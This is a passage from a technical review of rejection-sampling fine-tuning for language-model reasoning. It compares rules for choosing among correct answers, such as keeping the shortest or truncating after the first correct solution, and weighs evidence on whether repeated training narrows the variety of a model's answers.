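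S(ℓ)^(K^t).

Two rounds of keeping the shortest of four correct answers therefore have the same effect as one round of keeping the shortest of 16. Half of the model's answers would then be as short as the shortest 4% of its original ones. The exponent stays at one with first-correct selection, however many rounds the developer runs. The same calculation works for any other fixed score, such as a judge's rating.

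The preference can easily outweigh the verifier's effect. Keeping the top-ranked of K correct answers moves the training data away from the model's ordinary correct answers by a KL divergence of

log K − (K − 1)/K,

which is 1.2 nats for K = 8. By comparison, discarding the wrong answers moves the data by only the 0.05 nats found earlier for a problem with a 95% success rate. On an easy problem, then, the model learns mostly the preference. On a hard problem with a single correct sample there is nothing to rank, and the rule has no effect.

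### Keeping the shortest correct answer

Developers have mostly used such rules to save tokens, since longer answers cost more. The best-known early example is Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, from January 2025. To make its short-reasoning models more economical, Moonshot drew eight samples per question and fine-tuned on the shortest correct one (Lorup, 2026, *Concise-9B*).

In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on their own shortest correct answers. For each training question in GSM8K or MATH, they drew 16 samples at temperature 0.7 and kept the shortest correct one, then trained for one epoch. Outputs became 13% shorter on GSM8K and 10% shorter on MATH. Accuracy changed little, to 98.8% of its original level on GSM8K and 101.7% on MATH.

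Shortening the answers further this way takes many more samples. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the length of the collected answers falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling shortens them by the same amount. If 16 samples (four doublings) cut the length by 12%, each doubling cuts it by about three percentage points. On that trend, halving the length would take more than 100,000 samples per question.

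Munkhbat and colleagues therefore also changed the prompt. They put eight short worked examples from GPT-4o before each question, and the models wrote much shorter answers. The fine-tuned models later did so without the examples. Combining this with shortest-correct selection cut output by 36% on GSM8K and 24% on MATH, or 30% on average. The 30% depends on GPT-4o's writing style, so the 12% is the better estimate of what selection achieves alone. With the short examples, the models also failed to solve some hard questions, so the researchers added 16 ordinary samples per question and chose the shortest correct answer from the combined set.

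Fine-tuning on short answers preserves accuracy better when the model writes the answers itself. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's concise solutions shortened outputs on MATH by 13% but reduced accuracy to 90.5% of its original level. When the models wrote their own solutions after seeing short human examples, fine-tuning shortened outputs by 12% and kept accuracy at 99.7% of its original level.

The developer also has to compare answer lengths within each question. Munkhbat and colleagues tried pooling the answers to all questions and keeping the shortest, which favors questions that need little reasoning. Compared with choosing within each question, this cut length by 36% instead of 29%, but average accuracy fell from 99% to 96% of the original level, and from 91% to 76% for Gemma-2-2B.

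Even when the program chooses within each question, answers to easy problems shorten the most. With the GPT-4o examples, MATH answers became 20 to 40% shorter at the two easiest levels and less so at harder ones. Munkhbat and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had been using unnecessary words on easy questions. The selection rule would also tend to shorten easy answers more, because an easy question has more correct answers to choose from.

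There is little direct evidence on how fast the preference compounds. Munkhbat and colleagues compared their single round of 16 samples with Rational Metareasoning, a 2024 method that ran four rounds of four samples and rewarded brevity and usefulness. The two methods shortened outputs by about the same amount. In the idealized calculation, four rounds of four would match a single round of 256, so either the usefulness term kept outputs longer or real fine-tuning is far from fully reproducing the selected distribution. In preliminary experiments without the usefulness term, repeated rounds shortened answers more than a single round, and accuracy also improved.

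### Concise-9B

In the most thorough test so far, from November 2026, Lorup applied the rule to Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out long reasoning, called thinking, before it answers. In each of two rounds, the current model drew four samples for each of 3,000 problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per sample. Lorup kept the two shortest samples that were correct and had finished within the limit. The training set also included some answers that the model wrote after reading its own four attempts. These made up 9% of the set, and Lorup did not test the recipe without them.

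The resulting model, Concise-9B, used about a third fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B accuracy | Concise-9B accuracy | Concise-9B tokens relative to Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,983 held-out problems, 32K thinking limit | 82.2% | 82.0% | 0.66 |
| 498 development problems, single sample | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.61 |
| 498 development problems, pass@4 | 91.9% | 92.0% | 0.61 |
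| 1,276 hard problems, 32K thinking limit | 73.2% | 72.9% | 0.69 |
| 1,276 hard problems, continued to 80K | 75.7% | 73.7% | 0.64 |

Lorup tested for equivalence as well as for a difference. The two models' accuracies were equivalent within one percentage point on the held-out problems, and their pass@4 was equivalent within two points on the development problems. The pass@4 result gives no sign of lost variety over four samples, although a loss might only appear with many more.

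To find out what the training removed, Lorup interrupted each model every 2,048 thinking tokens and made it state an answer. The answer counts as fixed from the first interruption after which every stated answer matches the final one. On the hard problems, 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking came after that point, compared with 64% on the confirmation set of another 2,275 problems. The model usually settled on an answer well before it stopped checking it, even when the answer was wrong.

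| Average thinking tokens per problem, both sets | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is fixed | 5,137 | 4,538 | 600 |
| After the answer is fixed | 7,506 | 3,692 | 3,814 |

So 86% of the saving came from cutting the thinking after the answer had settled, and the rest came from reaching the answer sooner. Lorup checked this by stopping Qwen3.5-9B on each hard problem at the length where Concise-9B had finished. Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers were right on 866 problems, while Concise-9B got 930 right. Part of this gap arises because a forced answer is worse than one the model reaches naturally, but further ordinary samples from Qwen3.5-9B beat the forced answers by only 9 to 32 problems. Concise-9B had therefore learned to do more than cut its old reasoning short.

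Stopping the original model early works much worse. When Lorup ended Qwen3.5-9B's thinking as soon as three consecutive stated answers agreed, the model used 45% of the tokens on the hard problems but lost 9.2 points of accuracy. The model often gives the same wrong answer several times before finding its mistake.

Concise-9B does worse on problems that need very long reasoning. On the hard problems, 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts hit the 32K-token limit, compared with 93 of Concise-9B's. When Lorup let those attempts continue to 80K tokens, Qwen3.5-9B solved another 32 problems and Concise-9B another 11. This left Concise-9B 25 problems behind in total (95% interval 1 to 49), a gap that a test with a tight token limit would have missed. Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems, where Concise-9B scored more than five percentage points lower.

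The 8,000-token limit during data collection may be part of the cause. No correct answer longer than that could enter the training set, although Qwen3.5-9B averages 16,000 tokens on the development problems. The training problems were probably easier, since many came from GSM8K and the MATH training set, but the limit still filters by length before the selection rule applies. The rule affects which answers are kept only when at least three of the four samples are correct and complete. Lorup did not train a model on two randomly chosen correct samples under the same limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of keeping the shortest answers from that of the limit.

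Among answers to the same problem, shorter ones are somewhat more reliable. Lorup compared pairs of Qwen3.5-9B attempts at the same hard problem, one right and one wrong, and the shorter attempt was right in 60% of 387 pairs. This is a mild reason to prefer short answers besides saving compute, but it doesn't apply directly once a verifier has removed the wrong answers.

The saving also depends on the starting model. After training, Qwen3.5-4B, on which Lorup developed the recipe, used 0.57 times its original tokens on the development problems. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from a different developer, saved only 1 to 4%. Before training, it already used 9,800 tokens per development problem, the same as Concise-9B after training. Lorup's explanation is that selection can only exploit differences in length among a model's own correct answers. Olmo's samples may also have been more alike because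 it ran at temperature 0.6, while the Qwen models ran at 1.0.

Lorup ran each training round once, so the confidence intervals cover the choice of problems but not the variation between training runs.

### Cutting a response after the first correct solution

Reasoning models often solve a problem several times within one response. In first-correct truncation, the developer shortens the response by cutting everything after the first solution that reaches the right answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When asked to add two and three, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens.

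Another language model split the responses into solutions, each ending in an explicit answer. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. Later solutions mostly repeated earlier reasoning. The second often checked the first by the same method, and the third was more likely to try a new approach.

To build training data, Chen and colleagues drew ten samples per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and discarded the wrong ones. They then compared four ways of making a short example:

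- The shortest response keeps the whole text of the shortest correct sample, which averaged 1,051 tokens.
- First-correct truncation ends the text at the first correct solution. The shortest such text averaged 681 tokens.
- Truncation with reflection continues to the second solution that reaches the right answer, for an average of 879 tokens.
- Greedily diverse solutions continue for as long as each new solution brings a new method, for an average of 857 tokens.

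They added the reflection variant because they worried that plain truncation would turn a reasoning model back into a conventional one. Most responses are right at the first attempt, so the truncated examples contained only 1.1 solutions on average. Training on them would give the model very few examples of checking an answer or recovering from a mistake.

All the truncation results come from SimPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of responses and makes the model likelier to write the preferred one than the rejected one. The short example was the preferred response and the longest correct sample was the rejected one. These are the results on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems:

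| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Fine-tuning on the shortest response | 93.2% | 2,360 |
| SimPO, shortest response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| SimPO, first-correct truncation | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| SimPO, truncation with reflection | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| SimPO, greedily diverse solutions | 91.8% | 1,286 |

Plain truncation saved the most tokens, but the number of problems solved fell by ten out of 500. With reflection, the number fell by one, and the model still used 45% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that hard problems need some reflection, although a difference of nine problems between two training runs is weak evidence. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the reflection variant cut tokens from 9,481 to 5,155 and solved one problem fewer. On GSM8K, it cut tokens by 46%, and accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.0%.

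Ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest response, the only plain RFT run in the table, reduced length by just 2%. SimPO reduced it by 22% with the same preferred responses, which suggests that much of the effect in preference training comes from pushing the model away from the long response. Munkhbat and colleagues and Lorup both got larger reductions from plain fine-tuning, so the 2% result must depend on details such as the model, the learning rate and the number of rounds.

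### Solved, or merely attempted?

Under plain fine-tuning, a truncated response would teach the model mainly at the cut, where it has to learn to finish instead of starting another check. The model wrote all the earlier tokens itself, so most of them would teach it little. But the examples may not make clear why it should finish at the cut. If nearly every training response ends after one correct solution, the model could fit the data equally well by stopping after any complete attempt, right or wrong.

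Truncated examples with a wrong first attempt would distinguish between the two explanations, because they continue until the model has corrected itself. Keeping the shortest of ten truncated texts removes many of these examples, since a response that starts with a mistake is usually longer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*ROM*, 2026) found this kind of shortcut in a related system. They left the reasoning model's weights unchanged and trained a small detector to read the model's internal activity and interrupt it once it had solved the problem. Of the 284 responses used to train the detector, 273 were correct on the first attempt, so the detector could score well by learning to tell first attempts from later ones.

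Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 15 responses in which Qwen3-8B first made a mistake and then corrected it. The detector cut off ten of them before the first correct solution was complete. The researchers then added training examples that began with a wrong attempt and continued to a right one, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite a correct first attempt so that it ended in a different answer. The retrained detector cut off only two of the 15 too early. On 130 responses without a self-correction, the rate of early cuts hardly changed (10.0% before retraining and 10.8% after).

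This evidence is about a detector, and nobody has shown the same failure in a model fine-tuned on truncated answers. The risk is similar, though, because both learn when to stop from examples in which the first attempt is nearly always correct. The remedy needs more care in fine-tuning, because a detector only has to label the rewritten mistake, whereas a language model would learn to write such mistakes unless the developer excluded those tokens from the loss.

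Wang and colleagues also tested whether one extra check is worth the added length. They retrained the detector to allow one more solution after the first correct one, much like Chen and colleagues' reflection variant. Outputs became 37% longer, and average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by only 0.25 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, allowing reflection made outputs 31% longer and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues' detector only interrupted the reasoning model, so the model kept its tendency to check its answers. A model trained on truncated answers may lose that tendency, so the reflection variant could matter more there.

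### Keeping likely or unlikely answers

A developer can also rank correct answers by how likely the model was to write them. The total log-probability of an answer drops with every additional token, so ranking by it also favors short answers. An average per token avoids that direct bias. The usual measure is perplexity,

exp(−(1/L) · Σ log π(token | prompt and preceding tokens)),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. A low perplexity means that the model found the text predictable.

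Keeping the most likely answer reinforces the model's existing tendencies. In the three-strategy example, suppose that answers using the common strategy A are also the most likely individually. Among eight draws, at least one uses A 99.9% of the time, so a single round would raise A's share of the training data from 67% to 99.9%.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GiFT*, tilt the choice in the opposite direction. Their method trains a model on its own programs and selects eight correct ones per task at random, giving each a weight of

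exp(perplexity / 2).

A program with a perplexity of 2 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a perplexity of 1.2. Mildly favoring less likely programs is meant to counteract the model's tendency to write the same few programs repeatedly, which would otherwise grow from round to round.

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B for three rounds. GiFT beat ordinary RFT by 1.2% on MBPP+, 2.3% on CodeInsight and 9.8% on APPS+, three sets of programming tasks. However, GiFT also has the model describe each program in words and write a new one from the description. The researchers credit the gains to this sampling method, and say choosing programs by perplexity helps over repeated rounds. These gains therefore don't show how much a preference for unlikely programs would add to ordinary RFT.

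### Letting a judge choose

When a model solves a problem every time, its answers can't be ranked by correctness. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) asked whether a model can still learn from differences in quality among those answers. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 2,302 GSM8K training questions that it solved in all eight attempts.

They ranked the eight correct answers to each question in four ways. In the first, the model judged its own answers in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. In the second, the larger Qwen3-30B did the judging. The third ranked answers by average entropy per token, lowest first. The fourth was random, a control that studies of short answers usually lack.

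Two training methods then used each ranking. DPO, a preference method like SimPO, trained on the best and worst answers as a pair. The other combined ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer with a ranking loss, which penalizes the model for giving a worse answer a higher average log-probability per token than a better one. The table shows pass@1 on the GSM8K test.

| Ranking of the correct answers | DPO | Ranking loss |
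|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own judgment | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Lowest entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B's judgment | 75.5% | 70.3% |

The model scored 67.8% before fine-tuning and 68.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the stronger judge, DPO beat random choice by nearly eight points, so correct answers differ in ways that affect training. Part of that gain comes from a form of distillation, because a larger model made the judgments.

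The model was a poor judge of its own answers. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with those of Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.56 for the entropy rankings. Under the ranking loss, training on its own rankings left it nine points below training on random choices. Letting a model judge its own answers can therefore do harm even when every answer in the training set is correct. Checking a few hundred of its rankings against a stronger judge's would reveal the problem before training.

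Low-entropy selection did even better on a synthetic task of long additions and subtractions. Training on problems the model already solved every time raised pass@1 across all difficulties from 10.6% to 19.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 29.3% with the entropy ranking and the ranking loss. Pass@8 rose too, from 51.5% to 61.8%, so favoring predictable answers did not visibly narrow the model's range in this one round.

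This only seems to contradict Li and colleagues' preference for unlikely programs, because the two methods address different problems. Hiss and colleagues suggest that a base model's low-entropy answers may resemble the more orderly answers it would learn to give through instruction tuning. Consistent with this, ranking by entropy did not help the instruction-tuned version of the same model on GSM8K. The benefit may therefore be a one-time improvement in style, whereas Li and colleagues aimed to prevent a loss that builds up over several rounds.

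Both training methods that Hiss and colleagues compared differ from plain RFT because they also train the model against lower-ranked answers. The comparison of selection rules in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* uses preference pairs too. RFT does not train on the answers that the rule rejected, so the same ranking would probably have a weaker effect. Chen and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained on the shortest responses alone than when they paired them with rejected ones.

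## Does the method narrow the range of answers a model gives?

Repeated RFT can make a model's correct answers more alike even if the selection rule treats them all the same. Even so, when an answer key decides what is correct, RFT models have mostly kept or improved their chance of solving a problem given many attempts. The clearest losses occur when verifiers accept wrong answers or when models train many times on the same texts. Studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of variety.

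### Wording, answers and methods

Suppose four responses calculate the price of a $50 shirt at 20% off. Two multiply 50 by 0.8 and get $40, but explain it in different words. The third uses a different method, calculating the discount and subtracting it. The fourth subtracts 20 from 50 and gets a different final answer, $30.

RFT should reduce the variety of final answers, because it removes wrong answers and most problems have only one correct answer. Variety of method is more useful, because the model can try a second method when the first fails. Variety of wording probably matters least for solving problems.

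Researchers often measure variety in wording by counting n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and reporting what share of them are distinct. For variety in method, they compare the equations in the responses or the structure of the programs. They also compute the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. This average reflects both wording and method.

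Any measure based on the share of distinct items falls as the number of responses grows. In the earlier example with strategies A, B and C, four correct answers contain 1.9 different strategies on average, or 0.48 per answer. Forty correct answers from the same model contain 2.9, or 0.07 per answer. A model that becomes more accurate gives more correct answers, which can look less varied simply because there are more of them.

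Collision probability avoids this problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines it as the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For strategies, it is C = 1 − H, where H is the chance, defined earlier, that two correct answers use different strategies. The effective number of strategies, 1/C, is how many equally common strategies would give the same C. In the example, C is 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9.

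### What pass@k can show

Pass@k depends only on how often the model solves each problem. A model that writes the same correct solution word for word every time has a pass@k of 100% at every k, so pass@k can't show a loss of variety in wording or methods. It does fall when correct final answers become rare.

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k always rise or fall together, but their averages over a benchmark can move in opposite directions if training helps with some problems and hurts with others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to 45.5%, but average pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 57%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 16 attempts.

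Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, express this as a bound for k of 2 or more:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2),

where e is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Training usually lowers e, but it can also raise v. At k = 2 the two sides are equal, and in the example average pass@2 slips from 51% to 50.5% even though the average error rate drops from 70% to 54.5%. At larger k the true average can lie far below the bound.

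Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a loss of variety that hardly shows in pass@k. All their models solved 94 to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts. Among correct answers, the effective number of distinct solutions per problem was 1.7 for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 for two versions with further training. Those versions also gave far more correct answers (about 15 out of 16, compared with 8.5), so part of their overall loss of variety came from the removal of wrong answers, and the rest from a narrowing among correct ones. These models had been through other kinds of training, so the result is not specific to RFT.

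### Narrowing over rounds and epochs

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) provide the most direct evidence from plain RFT in *Progress or Regress?*. They first trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the solutions supplied with each dataset. In every later round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem from the latest model at temperature 0.75, then trained it further on all the correct ones for three epochs. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% after the first round to a peak of 53.9%. Across the experiments, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

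They then measured distinct n-grams, embedding similarity and distinct equations in Mistral-7B's responses, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Variety fell on all three measures in both groups. The number of correct answers grew, which could explain part of the fall in distinct n-grams and equations in that group. It can't explain the change in embedding similarity, because that measure is an average over pairs of responses, or the fall in variety among incorrect answers, because their number shrank. The narrowing therefore looks real, though its size is less certain.

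Wu and colleagues also collected the test problems that a later model solved by greedy decoding but the first-round model did not. With up to 64 samples per problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. Further rounds had mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, as the formula for accepted samples predicts. The study reports pass@k at large k only for the first-round model, so it doesn't show whether the loss of variety made any problems unsolvable.

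The results were worse on problems outside the training set. The models were trained on GSM8K, and successive rounds of RFT lowered their accuracy on algebra problems from MATH. Repeated DPO raised accuracy there, but more on easy problems than on hard ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost variety may limit how well a model handles new problems. Their largest experiment weakens that explanation, because LLaMA-2-70B, trained by alternating RFT and DPO, improved on MATH even though its solutions also became less varied.

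Dang and colleagues studied the effect of longer training within a single run by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath. Another model had written the solutions, so this was not RFT. They drew 100 samples for each GSM8K test problem and measured the variety of final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings. All three became less varied as Gemma's training continued, until the model gave most of the probability for a problem to a single solution. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 and 100%, as in the two-problem example.

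Their remedy is to average the weights from early and late in training:

w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late.

The early weights come from the end of the first epoch. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late one and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, it did 5 to 7% better than the late model when a reward model or a majority vote chose among many samples. Reinforcement learning also gave the best results when it started from the averaged model. Raising the sampling temperature restored some variety too, but it lowered accuracy, and pass@k stayed below the averaged model's.

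Averaging requires only a saved early checkpoint, so it would be easy to try after RFT, although Dang and colleagues did not test it there. The problem it solves may be smaller in other settings. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 examples with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, variety declined, but pass@k at 16 and 32 still rose, though more slowly.

### Experiments without a collapse

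Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, ran plain rejection sampling over several rounds and changed only the verifier. In the first version, Qwen-1.5-7B judged its own GSM8K answers, writing a short justification and then a verdict. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. When they checked the model's answers against the true answers instead, pass@k did not fall. It fell again for large k when the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B was the judge.

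They attribute this to an imperfect verifier, which accepts some wrong answers that the model then concentrates on. The bias compounds over rounds, as in the earlier example of the flaky test suite, but here it favors a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and one tempting wrong answer 60% of the time. The verifier accepts the right answer 50% of the time and the tempting one 90% of the time, and rejects all others. If training reproduces the accepted samples exactly, each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by 1.8. After three rounds, the success rate is 2.8%, and pass@32 has dropped from 97% to 59%. Average accuracy can still rise, because the verifier does better on other problems.

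Other plain RFT experiments with reliable verifiers also showed no loss. ReST-EM's large model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tried, and Concise-9B kept its pass@4 even though it was trained on its shortest answers. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a STaR-style loop in which pass@8 rose in both rounds, on both easy and hard problems. In four independent runs, the second gain was about a quarter of the first on the easy problems and just over half on the hard ones. However, pass@4 and pass@8 are not very sensitive to the loss of rare solutions.

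The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared three models trained with reinforcement learning with their shared starting model on three small sets of competition problems. Pass@10 was higher after training in seven of the nine comparisons, and the researchers found no consistent collapse. But the average gain in pass@k shrank from 3.2 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, so the trained models may well fall behind at larger k. Each test set contains only 30 or 40 problems, so a single problem is worth about three points.

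In the same comparison, a model fine-tuned on reasoning derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.7 points on the 2024 AIME at k = 1 and 13.5 points at k = 10. Fine-tuning can evidently widen the range of problems a model solves if the data contain solutions the model would seldom write. RFT data come from the model itself, so they contain fewer such solutions.

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning inherently tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on human answers to three opinion surveys, then divided each model's collision probability by that of the human respondents. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

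A second version of the test used human-written programs and compared the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied code than the human programmers and two wrote less varied code. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. However, training on a small dataset could move a model away from that level. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level on the surveys, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in training before it recovered.

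Their theory explains why a good fit must restore variety:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model).

As the model gets closer to the distribution behind its training data, the two collision probabilities must converge. The bound is useful for short answers such as survey options. For a long written solution, the KL divergence can easily exceed 1 nat, and the bound then rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

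RFT trains a model on its own correct answers. If the rule for choosing among them is neutral and the model fits the data well, their variety should stay about the same. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to narrow the range of answers, and any narrowing must come from the data or from an imperfect fit.

### Which explanations fit?

| Experiment | Plain RFT? | Variety of solutions | Pass@k at the largest k tested |
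|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, after a first round on supplied solutions | Fell | Not reported for later rounds |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Rose |
| Song and colleagues, true answers | Yes | Not reported | Did not fall |
| Song and colleagues, model as judge | Yes, with an unreliable verifier | Not reported | Fell |
| Dang and colleagues | No, another model wrote the solutions | Fell | Fell |
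| Hochlehnert and colleagues | No, mostly reinforcement learning | Not reported | Mixed |

None of the plain RFT experiments in the table reports both the variety of solutions and pass@k over later rounds, so the results are compatible. With an answer key, a model could come to use fewer methods and still solve as many problems.

Wrong answers accepted by the judge explain the results of Song and colleagues well, because the loss of variety disappeared when responses were checked against the true answers instead. They can't be the whole explanation elsewhere, since Wu and colleagues also checked final answers against a key and still saw correct responses become more alike. Flawed reasoning behind correct answers might play a part. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that samples stayed varied through five rounds when a program also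 checked the reasoning. But the paper used Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap, so its results can't show whether the solution methods stayed varied.

The results of Dang and colleagues and the early peak in pass@100 that Ni and colleagues saw are both consistent with too many passes over the same texts. Less repetition may also help explain why Song and colleagues saw no loss with true answers. They trained on 128,000 examples per round. With 128 samples per problem, even 1,320 problems would supply about 90,000 correct samples in the first round, so the model would see each one about one and a half times. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, made three passes in every round. The two studies also used different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

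A similar narrowing appeared in reinforcement learning, a different method that draws new samples during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH problems, with eight samples per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the weight of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

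They call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight samples, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't add to the problems the model solves, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In one variant of their method, leaving out problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight raised pass@256 on the MinervaMath benchmark from 77.9% to 80.8%, almost the base model's 80.9%. It also lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 35.0%.

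By this reasoning, RFT is even more prone to overtraining, because every problem in its dataset has at least one correct sample. In the reinforcement learning experiments, training only on unsolved problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, but those experiments used updates that made wrong answers less likely, which RFT lacks. Stopping early and limiting the share of easy problems would both apply to RFT. The results of ReST-EM suggest that overtraining is avoidable, at least at the values of k that Singh and colleagues tested.

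These RFT experiments should lose few rare solutions by chance. If Mistral-7B solved its GSM8K training problems as often as the test problems, 50 samples would give about 31 correct answers per problem. The earlier formula then predicts that the probability that two correct answers use different strategies falls by only 12% over four rounds. The loss would be much larger with one answer per problem, but none of the experiments in the table varied that number. In reinforcement learning, Dang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that chance alone can eventually leave just one of several equally good solutions. Once chance makes one solution more likely, the model samples it more often and training reinforces it further. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this in their analysis, but it does not add variety that the starting model lacked.

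A selection rule that prefers one style can make a model lose variety much faster, as in MusaCoder, where entropy fell tenfold when only the best program was kept. Wu and colleagues kept every correct answer, but sampling at temperature 0.75 had a similar effect. It made likely answers more likely to be sampled, and each round trained the model to reproduce those sharper probabilities.

Suppose two next tokens are equally good and the model prefers the first by 2 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75 raises the odds to 2^(1/0.75), or about 2.5 to 1. If the model learns these odds exactly and the process repeats, the odds reach 8.9 to 1 after four rounds, and the first token's share grows from 67% to 90%. Wu and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which removes some rare solutions from the data. But Song and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and excluded even more of the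 unlikely tokens, and their pass@k did not fall when they used true answers. Sharper sampling may therefore reduce the number of methods a model uses without reducing the number of problems it can solve.

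## Can a model be made to supply more varied training answers?

A selection rule can't add a method to the training set if none of the model's sampled answers uses it. Drawing more samples helps only slowly. A method that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts appears in 6% of batches of 64, and it takes about 700 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it. Pooling samples from several models, as Yuan and colleagues did, can fill some gaps. The other option is to change how a single model samples. If a different prompt made the model use the rare method one time in ten, four attempts would find it 34% of the time.

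### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad. If a useful token and a nonsensical one each have a 1% chance at temperature 1, they stay equally likely at every other temperature. Raising the temperature therefore helps up to a point, but beyond that it makes the model's answers much worse.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Alexander Gurung, Esmeralda Whitammer and Mirella Lapata drew four samples from Qwen3-4B for each of 1,833 very hard programming problems. The model solved 42 of the problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and only 34 at 2.5. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han found a similar peak at a higher temperature. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, the pass@100 of a similar 4-billion-parameter model rose from 85.1% at 0.8 to 91.0% at 2.6, then dropped steeply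 near 3.0.

### Planning before solving

Gurung and colleagues wanted the samples to differ in strategy, such as the choice of algorithm, and not only in wording. They had the model plan several approaches, then solve the problem once with each.

1. The model plans four approaches in a single response. In GROOT, the first of two versions, it writes a tree with different strategies at the top and the choices within each strategy below. It then picks four distinct paths through the tree and summarizes each one. The second version adapts Verbalized Sampling, a technique in which a model lists several possible answers with an estimated probability for each. Here the model lists approaches instead of answers.
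2. A new prompt gives the model the problem and one approach as a hidden instruction. The model has to reason as if it had found the approach itself, then write the program.
3. The pipeline discards responses that mention the approach, along with programs that fail the tests.
4. The model trains on the remaining responses, each paired with the problem alone.

If a₁ to aₙ are the approaches, the samples now come from the mixture

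μ(y | x) = (1/n) · Σ π(y | x, aᵢ)

instead of π(y | x). A program that the model would hardly ever write from the problem alone can be common in this mixture. As with STaR's hints, the model trains without the approach in its prompt, and so learns to use it unprompted.

The estimated probabilities in Verbalized Sampling are rough. In one published example they were 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.40, and only the approach rated 0.10 led to a correct program. The estimates may not matter much either, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, for complete answers, Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for many answers in one prompt, or slightly worse.

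### Results on very hard problems

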